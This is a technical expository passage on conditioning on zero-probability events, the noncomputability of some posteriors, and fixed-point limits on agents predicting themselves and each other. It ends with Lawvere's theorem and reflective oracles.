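The result for the example again depends on the original category. In Gauss, the process reduces to the observation "$D$ is 0" next to a normal distribution with variance $\tfrac12$. In BorelStoch, the same rewriting works with any version of the conditional, whose value at zero is arbitrary. Any two distributions on the line $x = y$ are therefore equal when placed next to the observation "$D$ is 0", which in effect multiplies everything by zero. Neither construction gives an agent in BorelStoch a definite posterior, though Cond at least treats this case as a failure.

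### Infinitesimal widths

Programmers usually handle exact data differently, by having the program multiply the weight of the current run by the probability density of the observed value. Jacobs (2021) shows in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* that this can make the answer depend on the units of measurement.

One program draws a person's height from a normal distribution with mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5 metres, and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the program observes that a measurement of the height, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, came out at exactly 2.0 metres. If the coin lands tails, the program observes nothing. Jacobs ran this program and got an average height of about 1.81 metres. When the same program was run with all lengths in centimetres, the average was about 170 centimetres.

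The posterior depends on the unit of length because the computer adds a plain number to a number per unit of length. A run with tails keeps its weight of 1. A run with heads is weighted by a density, which averages about 0.66 per metre, or 0.0066 per centimetre. Heads therefore has a posterior probability of about 40% in metres and 0.7% in centimetres.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that one should never condition on an event of probability zero without specifying which events of positive probability approach it. Jacobs builds this advice into a programming language where an observation states that a value lies in an interval whose width is a multiple of an infinitesimal $\varepsilon$. The weight of a run has the form $c\,\varepsilon^n$, where $n$ is the number of continuous observations, so runs with the smallest $n$ outweigh all others. In the height program, tails has weight 1 and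 heads has a weight that is a multiple of $\varepsilon$, so the average height is 1.7 metres whichever units the program uses.

This method can express both readings of $X = Y$. The program draws $x$ and then observes that a second normal variable lies within some distance of $x$. If the distance is $\varepsilon$, the weight is $2\varepsilon\,\varphi(x)$, and the posterior density is proportional to $e^{-x^2}$. If the distance is $|x|\,\varepsilon$, the weight has an extra factor of $|x|$, which gives the ratio reading. In Jacobs's approach, the programmer has to specify a width as well as the event.

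The width matters even more when a program can observe different quantities. In another of Jacobs's examples, a coin decides whether the program observes a person's height or their weight. Let $m_h$ and $m_w$ be the densities of the two measured values, and let $w_h$ and $w_w$ be the multiples of $\varepsilon$ that the programmer chose. The posterior probability that the program observed the height is then

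$$\frac{w_h\, m_h}{w_h\, m_h + w_w\, m_w}.$$

Changing the units now makes no difference, because the widths change along with the densities. But the answer depends on the ratio of the two widths however small $\varepsilon$ is, and the model of heights and weights doesn't determine that ratio.

### Limits that do not form a distribution

*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) raises two objections to this approach. One is that the limits do not form a probability distribution. Let $E_1 \supset E_2 \supset \dots$ be events of positive probability that shrink to an event $E$ of probability zero, and define the new probability of each event $A$ as the limit of $P(A \mid E_n)$. Then $E$ gets probability zero, because $P(E \mid E_n)$ is zero for every $n$. But each $E_k$ gets probability one, because it contains all the later events. In a probability distribution, the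 intersection of a sequence of events with probability one also has probability one, so $E$, which is the intersection of the $E_k$, would need probability one.

In the running example, an agent that followed this rule exactly would learn that $X = Y$ and then give $X = Y$ probability zero. This objection does not apply to events that concern only $X$, for which the limits form a distribution with density proportional to $e^{-x^2}$ for strips and $|x|\,e^{-x^2}$ for wedges. For the pair, we can require only that the averages of bounded continuous functions converge. Saad accepts such limits if all the neighbourhoods come from one observed variable. By a theorem of Pfanzagl, the averages then converge to those under a disintegration for almost every value of that variable.

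Saad's other objection is that some of Jacobs's programs do not describe a measurement. One such program observes either a height of 2 metres or a weight of 90 kilograms. This event overlaps with the event of observing either a height of 1 metre or a weight of 90 kilograms, since both include every case in which the coin selects weight and the scale reads 90. Two different values of one variable could not occur together, so the program does not observe the value of a single variable, and there is no disintegration for its answers to agree with. The objection seems fair when the program is meant to model an agent, because an agent that sees a reading in metres knows that the coin selected height and has no use for the disjunction.

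Saad's alternative requires every program to compute one observed quantity $z = t(x)$ from its random draws $x$, and then derives a formula for the posterior. Along the set where $t(x) = z$, the posterior density is

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{p(x)}{p_Z(z)\, J(x)},$$

where $J(x)$ measures how fast the observation changes as the draws change. For the difference, $J$ is $\sqrt2$ everywhere, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-x^2}$. For the ratio, $J$ is $\sqrt2/|x|$ on the line $x = y$, and dividing by it produces the factor $|x|$. One formula thus yields both readings, depending on $t$.

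The formula also covers programs that branch. Suppose a coin decides whether $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 1 or is itself a fair toss with values 0 and 1, and the agent sees $Z = 1$. This event has probability $\tfrac14$, all of it from the second case, because a uniform draw equals 1 with probability zero. Multiplying by densities gives the second case a probability of only $\tfrac13$, because it treats a density of 1 as a probability of 1. Saad's rule gives the second case probability 1, because it keeps only the paths that produced the observed value with the fewest continuous degrees of freedom.

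Saad adds the map $t$ to the bare event. An agent has grounds for choosing a particular map if it knows how its sensor depends on the world. The guarantee is still only almost-sure, though. Saad holds that a program's meaning lies in its answers across random data, and that no mathematical argument favours one posterior over another at a particular value. But an agent usually has only the particular value it observed.

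### Adding a metric

Trésor and Lukashchuk add a notion of distance to the model instead of an observed variable. The *maximum entropy principle* tells an agent with new information to adopt the distribution that satisfies it and departs as little as possible from the prior, as measured by relative entropy. One cannot apply this directly to the requirement that $X = Y$, because any distribution concentrated on an event of prior probability zero has infinite relative entropy from the prior. So Trésor and Lukashchuk require only that the mean squared distance to the event be at most $\sigma^2$, and then let $\sigma$ go to zero. For each $\sigma$, the solution is the prior reweighted by the factor

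$$e^{-a\, d(x, E)^2},$$

where $d(x, E)$ is the distance from the point $x$ to the event $E$, and $a$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. (They cap the distance for technical reasons, and the cap does not affect the limit.)

The ordinary distance in the plane from $(x, y)$ to the line $x = y$ is $|x-y|/\sqrt2$. The reweighted variance of $X$ is then $(1+a)/(1+2a)$, which falls from 1 toward $\tfrac12$ as $a$ grows. If distance is instead measured in a chart with coordinates $x$ and $x/y$, the limit is the ratio reading. Trésor and Lukashchuk prove that the limit is unique for a given metric, and that it agrees with the textbook formula when the agent observes one coordinate of a Euclidean space.

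The result of this proposal depends largely on the choice of metric. With ordinary distance, the weighting factor is $e^{-a(x-y)^2/2}$. An agent would multiply its prior by the same factor if an instrument with Gaussian error of variance $1/a$ had measured $x-y$ as zero. For each value of $a$, maximum entropy therefore gives the same result as an ordinary Bayesian update on a noisy reading. Trésor and Lukashchuk say that their method still requires choosing a metric but makes that choice an explicit part of the model.

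They also use a simulation to test whether the choice of metric has consequences. An object has a random orientation, a noisy sensor measures the full orientation, and a second instrument accepts a trial only if the object's compass direction is very close to a given value. The second instrument's tolerance is an angle in space in one version and a difference between dial readings in the other. An analyst who treats the compass direction as exact then estimates how steeply the object points upwards. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, the analyst's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time when the assumed metric matched the instrument. With the wrong metric, the coverage was wrong, and the error grew with the sensor's noise.

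The result was much weaker on real data. For directions of the ancient magnetic field recorded in rocks, metrics that account for the curvature of the sphere predicted held-out measurements slightly better than a flat metric at 7 of 11 sites. The simulation shows that the right metric exists when someone knows the instrument, but the rock data suggest that it may be hard to infer from observations alone.

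### The error of the instrument

The same kind of test works for $X$ and $Y$. If we draw a million pairs and keep those that differ by less than 0.01, about 5,600 remain, and the mean square of $X$ among them is close to $\tfrac12$. If we instead keep the pairs whose ratio is within 0.01 of 1, about 3,200 remain, with a mean square close to 1. An agent that knows which procedure selected its pair has sufficient grounds for its belief about $X$, because it is conditioning on an event of positive probability. Conditioning on exactly $X = Y$ is then a convenient approximation to conditioning within a small tolerance, and the procedure determines which approximation is right.

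An embedded agent's own hardware can be such a procedure. Suppose it stores $X$ and $Y$ with a fixed number of decimal places and finds that the two stored numbers match. The cells that it cannot see inside are squares of equal size, so its posterior is close to $e^{-x^2}$, up to a constant. Most computers instead store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. The spacing between neighbouring numbers then doubles whenever the size passes a power of two. The posterior after a match is approximately proportional to

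$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 |x| \rfloor}\, e^{-x^2},$$

a stepped version of the ratio reading, and its mean square is 0.996. Two agents with the same prior and the same report of equality should therefore disagree about $X$ if they store numbers in different formats.

An agent that hears only that $X$ and $Y$ are equal has to consider what could have produced the report. If it thinks the two selection procedures above are equally likely, each with a tolerance of 0.01, the report raises the probability of the first to about 64%, because the first passes more pairs. The mean square of $X$ is then about 0.68. If the second procedure, the ratio test, had a tolerance of 0.02 instead, it would pass twice as many pairs, and the mean square would be about 0.76. The ratio of the tolerances matters however small both of them are, as the ratio of the widths does in Jacobs's formula. For an agent that is unsure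 which instrument it is reading, these widths are properties of the instruments, which it can have evidence about. Saad calls the widths arbitrary, which is true when a programmer makes them up.

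## A posterior that exists but cannot be computed

The previous section's ambiguity disappears if an agent knows which quantity its instrument reports and some version of its posterior varies continuously with the reading. Any two continuous versions then agree on every reading the agent's model allows. But the agent may still be unable to compute the posterior. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a pair of random quantities between 0 and 1 that a program can simulate, although no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

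### Computable random variables

A real number is *computable* if a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy. A random variable is computable if a program that reads an endless string of fair coin tosses can do the same for its value, with probability 1. If the program had to answer on every string, it would read only a bounded number of tosses and couldn't produce an event of probability 1/3. Letting it run forever on a single string is enough to make such an event possible. All the standard textbook distributions are computable.

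A computable function is always continuous, since the program must produce each digit of its output from finitely many digits of its input. This rules out a universal procedure for conditioning. Suppose a coin flip decides whether $X$ is a fraction drawn at random from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, or a uniform real number. Anyone who knew $X$ exactly would know how the coin landed, because a uniform number is irrational with probability 1. But no finite number of digits shows whether a number is a fraction, so the posterior is discontinuous everywhere. Ackerman and colleagues point out that this case is fairly mild, because a program can approximate the posterior by checking whether $X$ is extremely close to one of the first $k$ fractions on the list, and its average error shrinks to zero at a known rate as $k$ grows.

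*Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi, 2016) gives a simple example of a worse case. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be an increasing list of fractions that a program can print, but whose limit $\alpha$ is not computable. (Adding $2^{-k}$ whenever the $k$-th program halts gives such a limit.) Let $Y$ be uniform between 0 and 1. The $n$-th binary digit of the reading $X$ is a fair toss if $Y > a_n$, and 0 otherwise. If ones keep appearing forever, $Y$ must be at least $\alpha$. Every digit is a fair toss for all such values of $Y$, so the posterior is uniform on $[\alpha, 1]$, and no program can calculate its density, $1/(1-\alpha)$.

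The posterior given finitely many digits is easy to compute. If the $n$-th digit is 1, the posterior given the first $n$ digits is uniform on $[a_n, 1]$. These posteriors converge to the exact one, but no program can determine how close they are, since it could then calculate $\alpha$.

### Hiding the halting problem in a posterior

In that example the posterior is still discontinuous, because readings that end in infinitely many zeros have different posteriors from the other readings but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. The construction by Ackerman and colleagues avoids this discontinuity and uses Turing's theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually halts.

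1. Number all programs $0, 1, 2, \dots$, and let $h(n)$ be the step at which program $n$ halts, or infinity if it never does.
2. Draw a program number $N$, with $P(N = n) = \tfrac45 \cdot 5^{-n}$.
3. Generate the binary digits of $X$, numbering their places from 0. Every digit is a fair toss except the one at place $h(N)$, which is 1 with probability only $\tfrac13$. If program $N$ never halts, there is no exception.

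To generate the digit at place $k$, one only has to run program $N$ for $k$ steps, so $X$ is computable. (For a version with both quantities between 0 and 1, the paper encodes $N$ in a real number.)

Now suppose an agent observes $X = x$ and wants the posterior for $N$. If program $n$ never halts, $X$ has density 1 given $N = n$. Otherwise the density is $\tfrac43$ where the digit of $x$ at place $h(n)$ is 0, and $\tfrac23$ where it is 1. Let $a_n(x)$ be three times this density, so that it equals 3, 4 or 2. Bayes' rule gives

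$$P(N = n \mid X = x) = \frac{a_n(x)\,5^{-n}}{\tau(x)}, \qquad \tau(x) = \sum_{m=0}^{\infty} a_m(x)\,5^{-m}.$$

The base-5 digits of $\tau(x)$ are $a_0(x), a_1(x), a_2(x), \dots$. A digit of 3 means that the corresponding program never halts, and a 2 or a 4 means that it does. Because only the digits 2, 3 and 4 occur, for any $n$ a close enough approximation to $\tau(x)$ determines the first $n$ digits.

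A program that could calculate even $P(N = 0 \mid X = x)$ for almost every $x$ would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible by Turing's theorem. One would build in when program 0 halts, if it does, which gives $a_0(x)$. Dividing $a_0(x)$ by the posterior probability gives $\tau(x)$, whose digits show whether the other programs halt. This method needs a random $x$, but one can remove the randomness by trying all strings of tosses in parallel and accepting an answer once strings with total probability above one half agree on it.

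Ackerman and colleagues prove the stronger result that no program can calculate the posterior on any set of readings with probability above $\tfrac56$. So no program can even approximate it on average, unlike in the example with fractions. They also show that a table of which programs halt would be enough to calculate the posterior. The densities above jump at fractions whose denominators are powers of two, but a second construction smooths out the jumps. Its posterior probabilities are infinitely differentiable functions of the reading, and no program can calculate them either.

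### The strength of conditioning

Ackerman and colleagues also rule out a general inference program that takes any simulable model and a reading, and outputs at least some true facts about the posterior and no false ones. An arbitrarily small change to a joint distribution can completely change its posterior at a given reading, because one can add a tiny probability of getting exactly that reading together with any chosen value of the unknown. So for any inference program that makes no false statements, one can write a model that runs the program on the model's own code and the reading. As long as the program outputs nothing about the posterior, the model keeps describing the original distribution in finer and finer detail. If the program ever outputs a fact, the model switches to a nearby distribution for which that fact is false. Since the program makes no false statements, it must never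 output anything about this model's posterior, and the model therefore describes exactly the original distribution.

In *On Computability and Disintegration*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015) study the operation that takes a joint distribution with a unique continuous disintegration and returns that disintegration, which is the whole family of posteriors. They prove that this operation is equivalent in computing power to *Lim*, which takes a convergent sequence and returns its limit without any information about how fast the sequence converges. This means that a single use of either operation can replace a single use of the other, with only computable steps before and after.

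In one direction, the posterior at a reading is the limit of the posteriors given smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of it. A program can calculate each of these but doesn't know when to stop. For the other direction, the 2015 paper gives a construction simpler than the one above. Draw program $m$ with probability $2^{-m-1}$, draw a reading $Z$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and let a light come on with probability $f(Z)/2$, where

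$$f(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + \cos(2^{k+1}\pi z) & \text{if program } m \text{ halts at step } k, \\ 1 & \text{if it never halts.} \end{cases}$$

The later program $m$ halts, the finer the ripple in $f$. A coarse interval of readings contains only whole cycles of a fine ripple, which average out, so an algorithm can calculate the interval's probability without waiting for $m$ to halt. The ripple doesn't average out at an exact reading, so given $Z = 0$, the posterior probability that the program was $m$ and the light came on is $2^{-m-1}$ if $m$ halts and half that if it doesn't.

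A single continuous posterior can be easier to compute than the general operation. The 2015 paper also gives one distribution whose posterior is not continuous and is by itself as powerful as Lim.

### Why noise helps

These results don't stop people from doing Bayesian statistics on computers, and Ackerman and colleagues explain why. Let $U$ be a computable quantity and $V$ any other computable unknown, possibly correlated with $U$. The agent observes $X = U + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of both and has a bounded, computable density $p_E$. They prove that the posterior for $U$ and $V$ is then computable. For a set $B$ of values of $V$,

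$$P(V \in B \mid X = x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_E(x - U)\,\mathbf{1}_{V \in B}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_E(x - U)\,\big]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{V \in B}$ is 1 if $V$ lies in $B$ and 0 otherwise. Both expectations average a computable weight over a distribution that a program can simulate. The density has to be computable separately, because a program for a distribution doesn't always yield one for its density. It does if the distribution is smooth enough, as the normal distribution is.

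The ripple example shows what the noise does. Treat $Z$ as a position on a circle of length 1, and add a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over the error multiplies the ripple of a program that halts at step $k$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 4^k}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, this factor is below $10^{-13}$ for $k = 7$ and far smaller for every later step. The agent can therefore calculate the posterior to about 13 decimal places by running each program for only seven steps. Whether a program halts after that still affects the posterior, but by too little to matter.

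As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the noisy posteriors converge to the exact one, but this does not give the agent a way to compute it. The ripple of a program that halts at step $k$ survives only when $\sigma$ is small compared with $2^{-k}$, so to know how small $\sigma$ must be, the agent would need to know how long the programs can run before halting. Ackerman and colleagues make the same point about their own construction.

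Posteriors are also computable if the observation takes values in a discrete set, each with positive probability. The agent can run its model repeatedly and keep the runs that match what it saw. With continuous readings, no run would ever match exactly, but if the readings are noisy, the agent can keep each run with probability proportional to $p_E(x - U)$.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming* (Di Gianantonio and Edalat, 2025) instead restricts what may count as an event. It defines an event and its opposite as two disjoint open sets, so a program can eventually confirm whichever one contains the outcome, and conditioning on such events is computable. "The reading is between 1.9 and 2.1" is such an event, with "below 1.9 or above 2.1" as its opposite, but "the reading is exactly 2" is not, because no finite number of digits confirms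 it.

### Computable kernels as a Markov category

There seems to be no published Markov category of computable kernels. The nearest is TopStoch, the category of topological spaces and continuous kernels, described in *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability* (2023). *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024) gives a test for continuity in TopStoch, which requires the probability $k(U \mid x)$ to be lower semicontinuous in $x$ for every open set $U$ of outputs. This means that the probability can drop suddenly at a point but not jump up. Ackerman and colleagues' definition of a computable kernel is equivalent to a computable version of this test, in which a program prints better and better lower bounds for $k(U \mid x)$.

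The missing category is not hard to assemble from these parts, though what follows is inference, not published theorems. The objects are complete metric spaces with a dense list of points whose distances a program can calculate, and the maps are computable kernels. Composing two computable kernels gives another, because a program can bound the necessary integrals from below. Copying and deleting are also computable. The category has distribution objects, since the distributions on such a space form another space of the same kind, and a computable kernel is by definition a computable function into that space.

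But conditionals do not always exist in the category of computable kernels. The joint state of $N$ and $X$ is a map in this category. A conditional of $N$ given $X$ would be a program for the posterior, and no such program exists. The conditional does exist in BorelStoch, which contains the same joint state. The posterior from the smoothed construction is continuous, so it is a map in TopStoch, but it is still not computable.

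Positivity and causality still hold for computable kernels, although they are usually proved from conditionals. Each axiom is an implication from one equation between maps to another. Computable kernels are also maps in BorelStoch, with the same composition and equality, so both axioms carry over from there. Fritz uses this argument for positivity in general. A constant output therefore can't carry hidden information here, although the lock does in quasi-Borel spaces.

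Infinite products fail for a different reason. The space of infinite binary sequences is an object of the category, but Fritz and Rischel's definition requires a state for every consistent family of finite parts. Every infinite binary sequence provides such a family, and each finite part has a program that prints it. There are uncountably many sequences but only countably many programs, so most of these families have no computable state. A repair would have to require a single program for the whole family, which the plain definition cannot express.

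The synthetic proof of de Finetti's theorem needs both conditionals and infinite products, so it doesn't apply to computable kernels. But Freer and Roy have a computable version of the theorem, which Ackerman and colleagues cite. With it, one can turn a program that generates an exchangeable sequence into one that computes the posterior over the hidden distribution from finitely many observations, often even when no density exists.

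### Computable but too expensive

An agent that can only run programs can use the conditional axiom in BorelStoch to prove properties of its posterior. To calculate the posterior, it also needs a model with some feature that makes the calculation possible, such as a discrete observation or noise with a known density. Most agents will meet this requirement because real instruments are noisy and report finitely many digits, but the noise has to be in the agent's model. If a modeller leaves it out for simplicity, the posterior may no longer be computable.

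A posterior can also be computable but take too long to compute. Suppose an agent draws a string of 300 bits at random, forgets it, and remembers only its image under a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to invert. The number of possible strings is finite, so a program could compute the posterior by checking all $2^{300}$ of them, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Ackerman and colleagues note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can even sample from such a posterior.

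The noise theorem has the same limitation. Suppose a hidden quantity has a standard normal distribution, and the instrument's error has a standard deviation of 0.001. For a reading near zero, the method of keeping matching runs accepts about one run in a thousand. With ten such independent measurements, it accepts about one in $10^{30}$. This model has an exact formula in Gauss, and better algorithms exist for it, but the theorem guarantees only that some program will finish.

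## Agents that predict themselves and each other

Some predictions are impossible however much computing time an agent has. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where both players are programs with unlimited computing time and full knowledge of each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ever ends. Even if they could somehow predict each other, no pair of definite choices would be consistent with both players' predictions. If the first player chose heads, the second would foresee this and choose tails, but the first would foresee that too and choose tails instead.

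Puzzles of this kind have a common core, a fixed-point theorem that William Lawvere proved in 1969.

### Lawvere's theorem

Let $A$ be a collection of agents, $B$ a collection of values, and $E(a,x)$ the value that agent $a$ assigns to agent $x$. These values form a table with a row for each agent. If every permitted function $h: A \to B$ appears as a row, then every permitted function $g: B \to B$ has a *fixed point*, a value $b$ with $g(b) = b$.

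For the proof, take any $g$ and let $h(x) = g(E(x,x))$. This function reads the diagonal of the table and applies $g$ to it. By assumption, $h$ is the row of some agent $a$, so $E(a,x) = h(x)$ for every $x$. Setting $x = a$ gives

$$E(a,a) = h(a) = g(E(a,a)),$$

so $E(a,a)$ is a fixed point of $g$.

People mostly use the theorem in reverse, to show that no complete table exists. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed value, so no table can contain every yes-or-no function of its own row labels, which is Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than elements. Higuchi (2026) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that if all functions between sets are permitted, the theorem's assumption holds only when $B$ has a single element, because any larger set has a function that moves every element. The theorem can therefore yield fixed points in larger sets only when fewer functions are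 permitted. In one of Higuchi's examples, the values are sets of whole numbers, and a function may put a number into its output only on the basis of finitely many numbers in its input. A complete table then exists, so every permitted function has a fixed point. Negation is not permitted, because finitely many numbers in the input cannot show that another number is missing from it.

Lawvere stated his theorem for categories with products, in which every map respects copying. In a footnote to *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), Abramsky and Zvesper remark that much weaker assumptions are enough, namely a way to put objects side by side and a copy map that works properly on points. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, also does without deletion and associativity. The proof copies only the agent $a$ whose row is $h$.

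### Random points

In a Markov category, a point of $A$ is a state, and copying respects a state only if the state is deterministic. The maps $E$, $g$ and $h$ may now be random too. Suppose that a state $a$ represents $h = g \circ E \circ \mathrm{copy}$, meaning that $E \circ (a \otimes x) = h \circ x$ for every state $x$. Setting $x = a$ gives

$$E \circ (a \otimes a) = g \circ E \circ \mathrm{copy} \circ a.$$

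If $a$ is deterministic, then $\mathrm{copy} \circ a = a \otimes a$, so $g$ leaves the state $E \circ (a \otimes a)$ unchanged. If $a$ is random, $a \otimes a$ draws two agents independently, while $\mathrm{copy} \circ a$ draws one agent and copies it. These differ as two coin tosses differ from one toss written down twice, so the argument does not give a fixed point.

The theorem therefore still holds if each row has a deterministic label, but it yields a fixed distribution instead of a fixed value. Swapping 0 and 1 has a fixed distribution, the fair coin. Every kernel on a non-empty finite set has one, so this version of the theorem does not rule out a table of all random yes-or-no functions. The theorem can still rule out tables with infinitely many possible values. The map from $n$ to $n+1$ on the whole numbers has no fixed distribution, because 0 would need probability zero and every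 other number would need the same probability as the one before it. So no table in BorelStoch contains every kernel from its row labels to the whole numbers.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent that reasons about other agents needs beliefs about their beliefs. BorelStoch can represent these, but it does not meet the more demanding requirement of a single space of agents that contains every possible way of predicting agents.

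Rischel recalls Kuratowski's theorem that every standard Borel space is either countable or isomorphic to the real line. If $X$ is uncountable, then $PX$ is also an uncountable standard Borel space, so $X$ is isomorphic to $PX$. Each element of $X$ can therefore represent a distribution over $X$, and every distribution has an element that represents it. This doesn't contradict Cantor's theorem, because there are only as many probability distributions on the real line as there are real numbers.

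An arbitrary isomorphism gives little information about what agents believe. Game theorists use a more informative one, based on John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. Each player has a *type*, and each type comes with a distribution over the unknown facts and the other player's type. For example, a coin lies under a cup, and Ann has looked at it but Ben has not. Ann has two types, "saw heads" and "saw tails", and Ben has one. Ben's type gives probability one half to heads together with "saw heads", and one half to tails together with "saw tails". Ann's type "saw heads" gives probability one to heads together with Ben's type. These three types determine what Ann believes about the coin, what she believes Ben believes about it, what she believes Ben believes about her beliefs, and so on without end.

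Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a *universal type space* in 1985, which contains every consistent hierarchy of this sort. If $S$ is the space of facts and both players have types in $T$, it satisfies

$$T \cong P(S \times T).$$

One builds a type level by level. The first level is a distribution over $S$, the second is a distribution over $S$ and the other player's first level, and each level must agree with those below it. For standard Borel spaces, this sequence determines a single distribution over $S$ and the other player's type, by Kolmogorov's extension theorem. In the language of Markov categories, a type space is a kernel $T \to S \otimes T$, since such kernels correspond to deterministic maps $T \to P(S \otimes T)$.

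Beliefs without weights are more troublesome. Suppose each of Ann's states lists which of Bob's states she considers possible, and each of Bob's states lists which of Ann's he considers possible. Ann *believes* a claim about Bob if it holds in every state she considers possible, and *assumes* it if it holds in those states and no others. Let $q(x)$ be the claim that in state $x$, Ann considers possible some state in which Bob considers $x$ possible. Suppose that in state $x_0$ Ann believes that Bob assumes "not $q$", and that she considers at least one of his states possible. In each of those states, Bob considers $x_0$ possible exactly when $q(x_0)$ is false. By definition, $q(x_0)$ is true exactly when he considers $x_0$ possible in at least one of them. So $q(x_0)$ is true exactly when it is false, which is a contradiction.

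Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler discovered this paradox, and Abramsky and Zvesper show that it is Lawvere's argument with two players. The paradox means that no model of this kind has a state for everything Ann or Bob could assume. The universal type space avoids the problem because it has a type for every distribution, rather than for every set of the other player's types.

### No list of all predictors

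Let $A$ be a standard Borel space of agents, and let $E(a,x)$ be the probability that agent $a$ gives to agent $x$ answering "1" to some fixed question. Suppose $E$ is measurable. The function

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \leq \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

is measurable and has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem some measurable predictor is missing from the table. The missing one is $h(x) = g(E(x,x))$. If it were the row of agent $a$, then $E(a,a)$ would have to be 1 if it was at most one half and 0 if it was more. All uncountable standard Borel spaces are isomorphic, so the row labels could come from any of them. This gives a short proof of part of Aumann's theorem from the section on priors over functions, without counting the steps needed to build a Borel set.

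The fair coin does not help here, although it solved the problem of swapping 0 and 1. The swap turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$, which has the fixed point one half. But the swap needs only a sample, whereas $g$ needs the number $p$ itself. Suppose an agent receives three independent samples from a prediction of its own answer and answers the opposite of the majority. It answers 1 with probability

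$$1 - 3p^2 + 2p^3,$$

which equals $p$ at $p = \tfrac12$, so the prediction can be correct. For any finite number of samples, the probability of answering 1 is a polynomial in $p$. It is therefore a continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself, and every such function has a fixed point. An agent that receives an endless sequence of samples can work out $p$ from the long-run frequency, apply $g$ and make every prediction wrong. Distribution objects and infinite products, which made it possible to state what an agent learns about a coin, thus also make this contradiction possible.

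One response is to allow only continuous predictors. In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks for a topological space $X$ of agents with a continuous map from $X$ onto the space of all continuous functions $X \to [0,1]$, where each function gives an agent's probability of cooperating with each opponent. Garrabrant would also like the space to contain FairBot, which cooperates with every opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with it. If FairBot meets UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability one minus its opponent's, both consistently cooperate with probability one half. Lawvere's argument gives no contradiction, because every continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point. However, Higuchi discusses McCallum's result that no such space exists if the functions carry the topology that makes evaluation behave as it should.

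### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein and colleagues get a complete list by restricting predictors in a different way. An *oracle* is a device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. Here a question consists of a machine $M$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The machine may toss coins, and it may also consult the same oracle. For machines that always output 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ is *reflective* if

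$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers yes}, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers no}.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes".

A machine can ask the oracle whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $q$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

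- If $1-q$ is above one half, the oracle must answer "yes", so $q = 1$ and $1-q = 0$, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is below one half, the oracle must answer "no", so $q = 0$ and $1-q = 1$, which is also a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, and $q = \tfrac12$ is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer "yes" to this question with probability one half, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. If the machine's question uses 0.3 instead of one half, then by the same reasoning the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0.7.

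The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns maps that send each point to a set of points.

1. A candidate consists of a probability of "yes" for every question and a value $\mathrm{eval}(M)$ between 0 and 1 for every machine, meant as the probability that $M$ outputs 1. The candidates form a compact convex set.
2. Each candidate has a set of permitted corrections. The corrected answer to $(M,p)$ is 1 if $\mathrm{eval}(M) > p$ and 0 if $\mathrm{eval}(M) < p$. If the two are equal, it is any number from 0 to 1.
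3. The corrected value of $M$ comes from running it for a single step. If that step asks a question that gets "yes" with probability $q$, and the machine continues as $N'$ after "yes" and as $N$ after "no", the new value is $(1-q)\,\mathrm{eval}(N) + q\,\mathrm{eval}(N')$.
4. A candidate that is one of its own permitted corrections is a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that one exists if every set of corrections is non-empty, closed and convex, and if limits of permitted corrections are permitted for the limiting candidate.

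The convexity in step 4 requires random answers. If the oracle could answer only "yes" or "no", the permitted answers at equality would be 0 and 1, with a gap between them. Random answers in effect fill the jump of $g$ at one half with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a tidier version of the proof for the case where the oracle must be reflective on all questions.

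However, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that no reflective oracle is computable. If one were, the contrarian machine could calculate its own $q$ to within one third instead of querying the oracle. Its output would then be definite, so $q$ would have to be 0 or 1. The machine could determine which from its approximation and would output the opposite, which is a contradiction. At least one reflective oracle is *limit computable*, though, meaning that a program can approximate its probabilities in the same open-ended way as the posteriors in the previous section. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* outlines a computable variant that is accurate only about machines that finish quickly.

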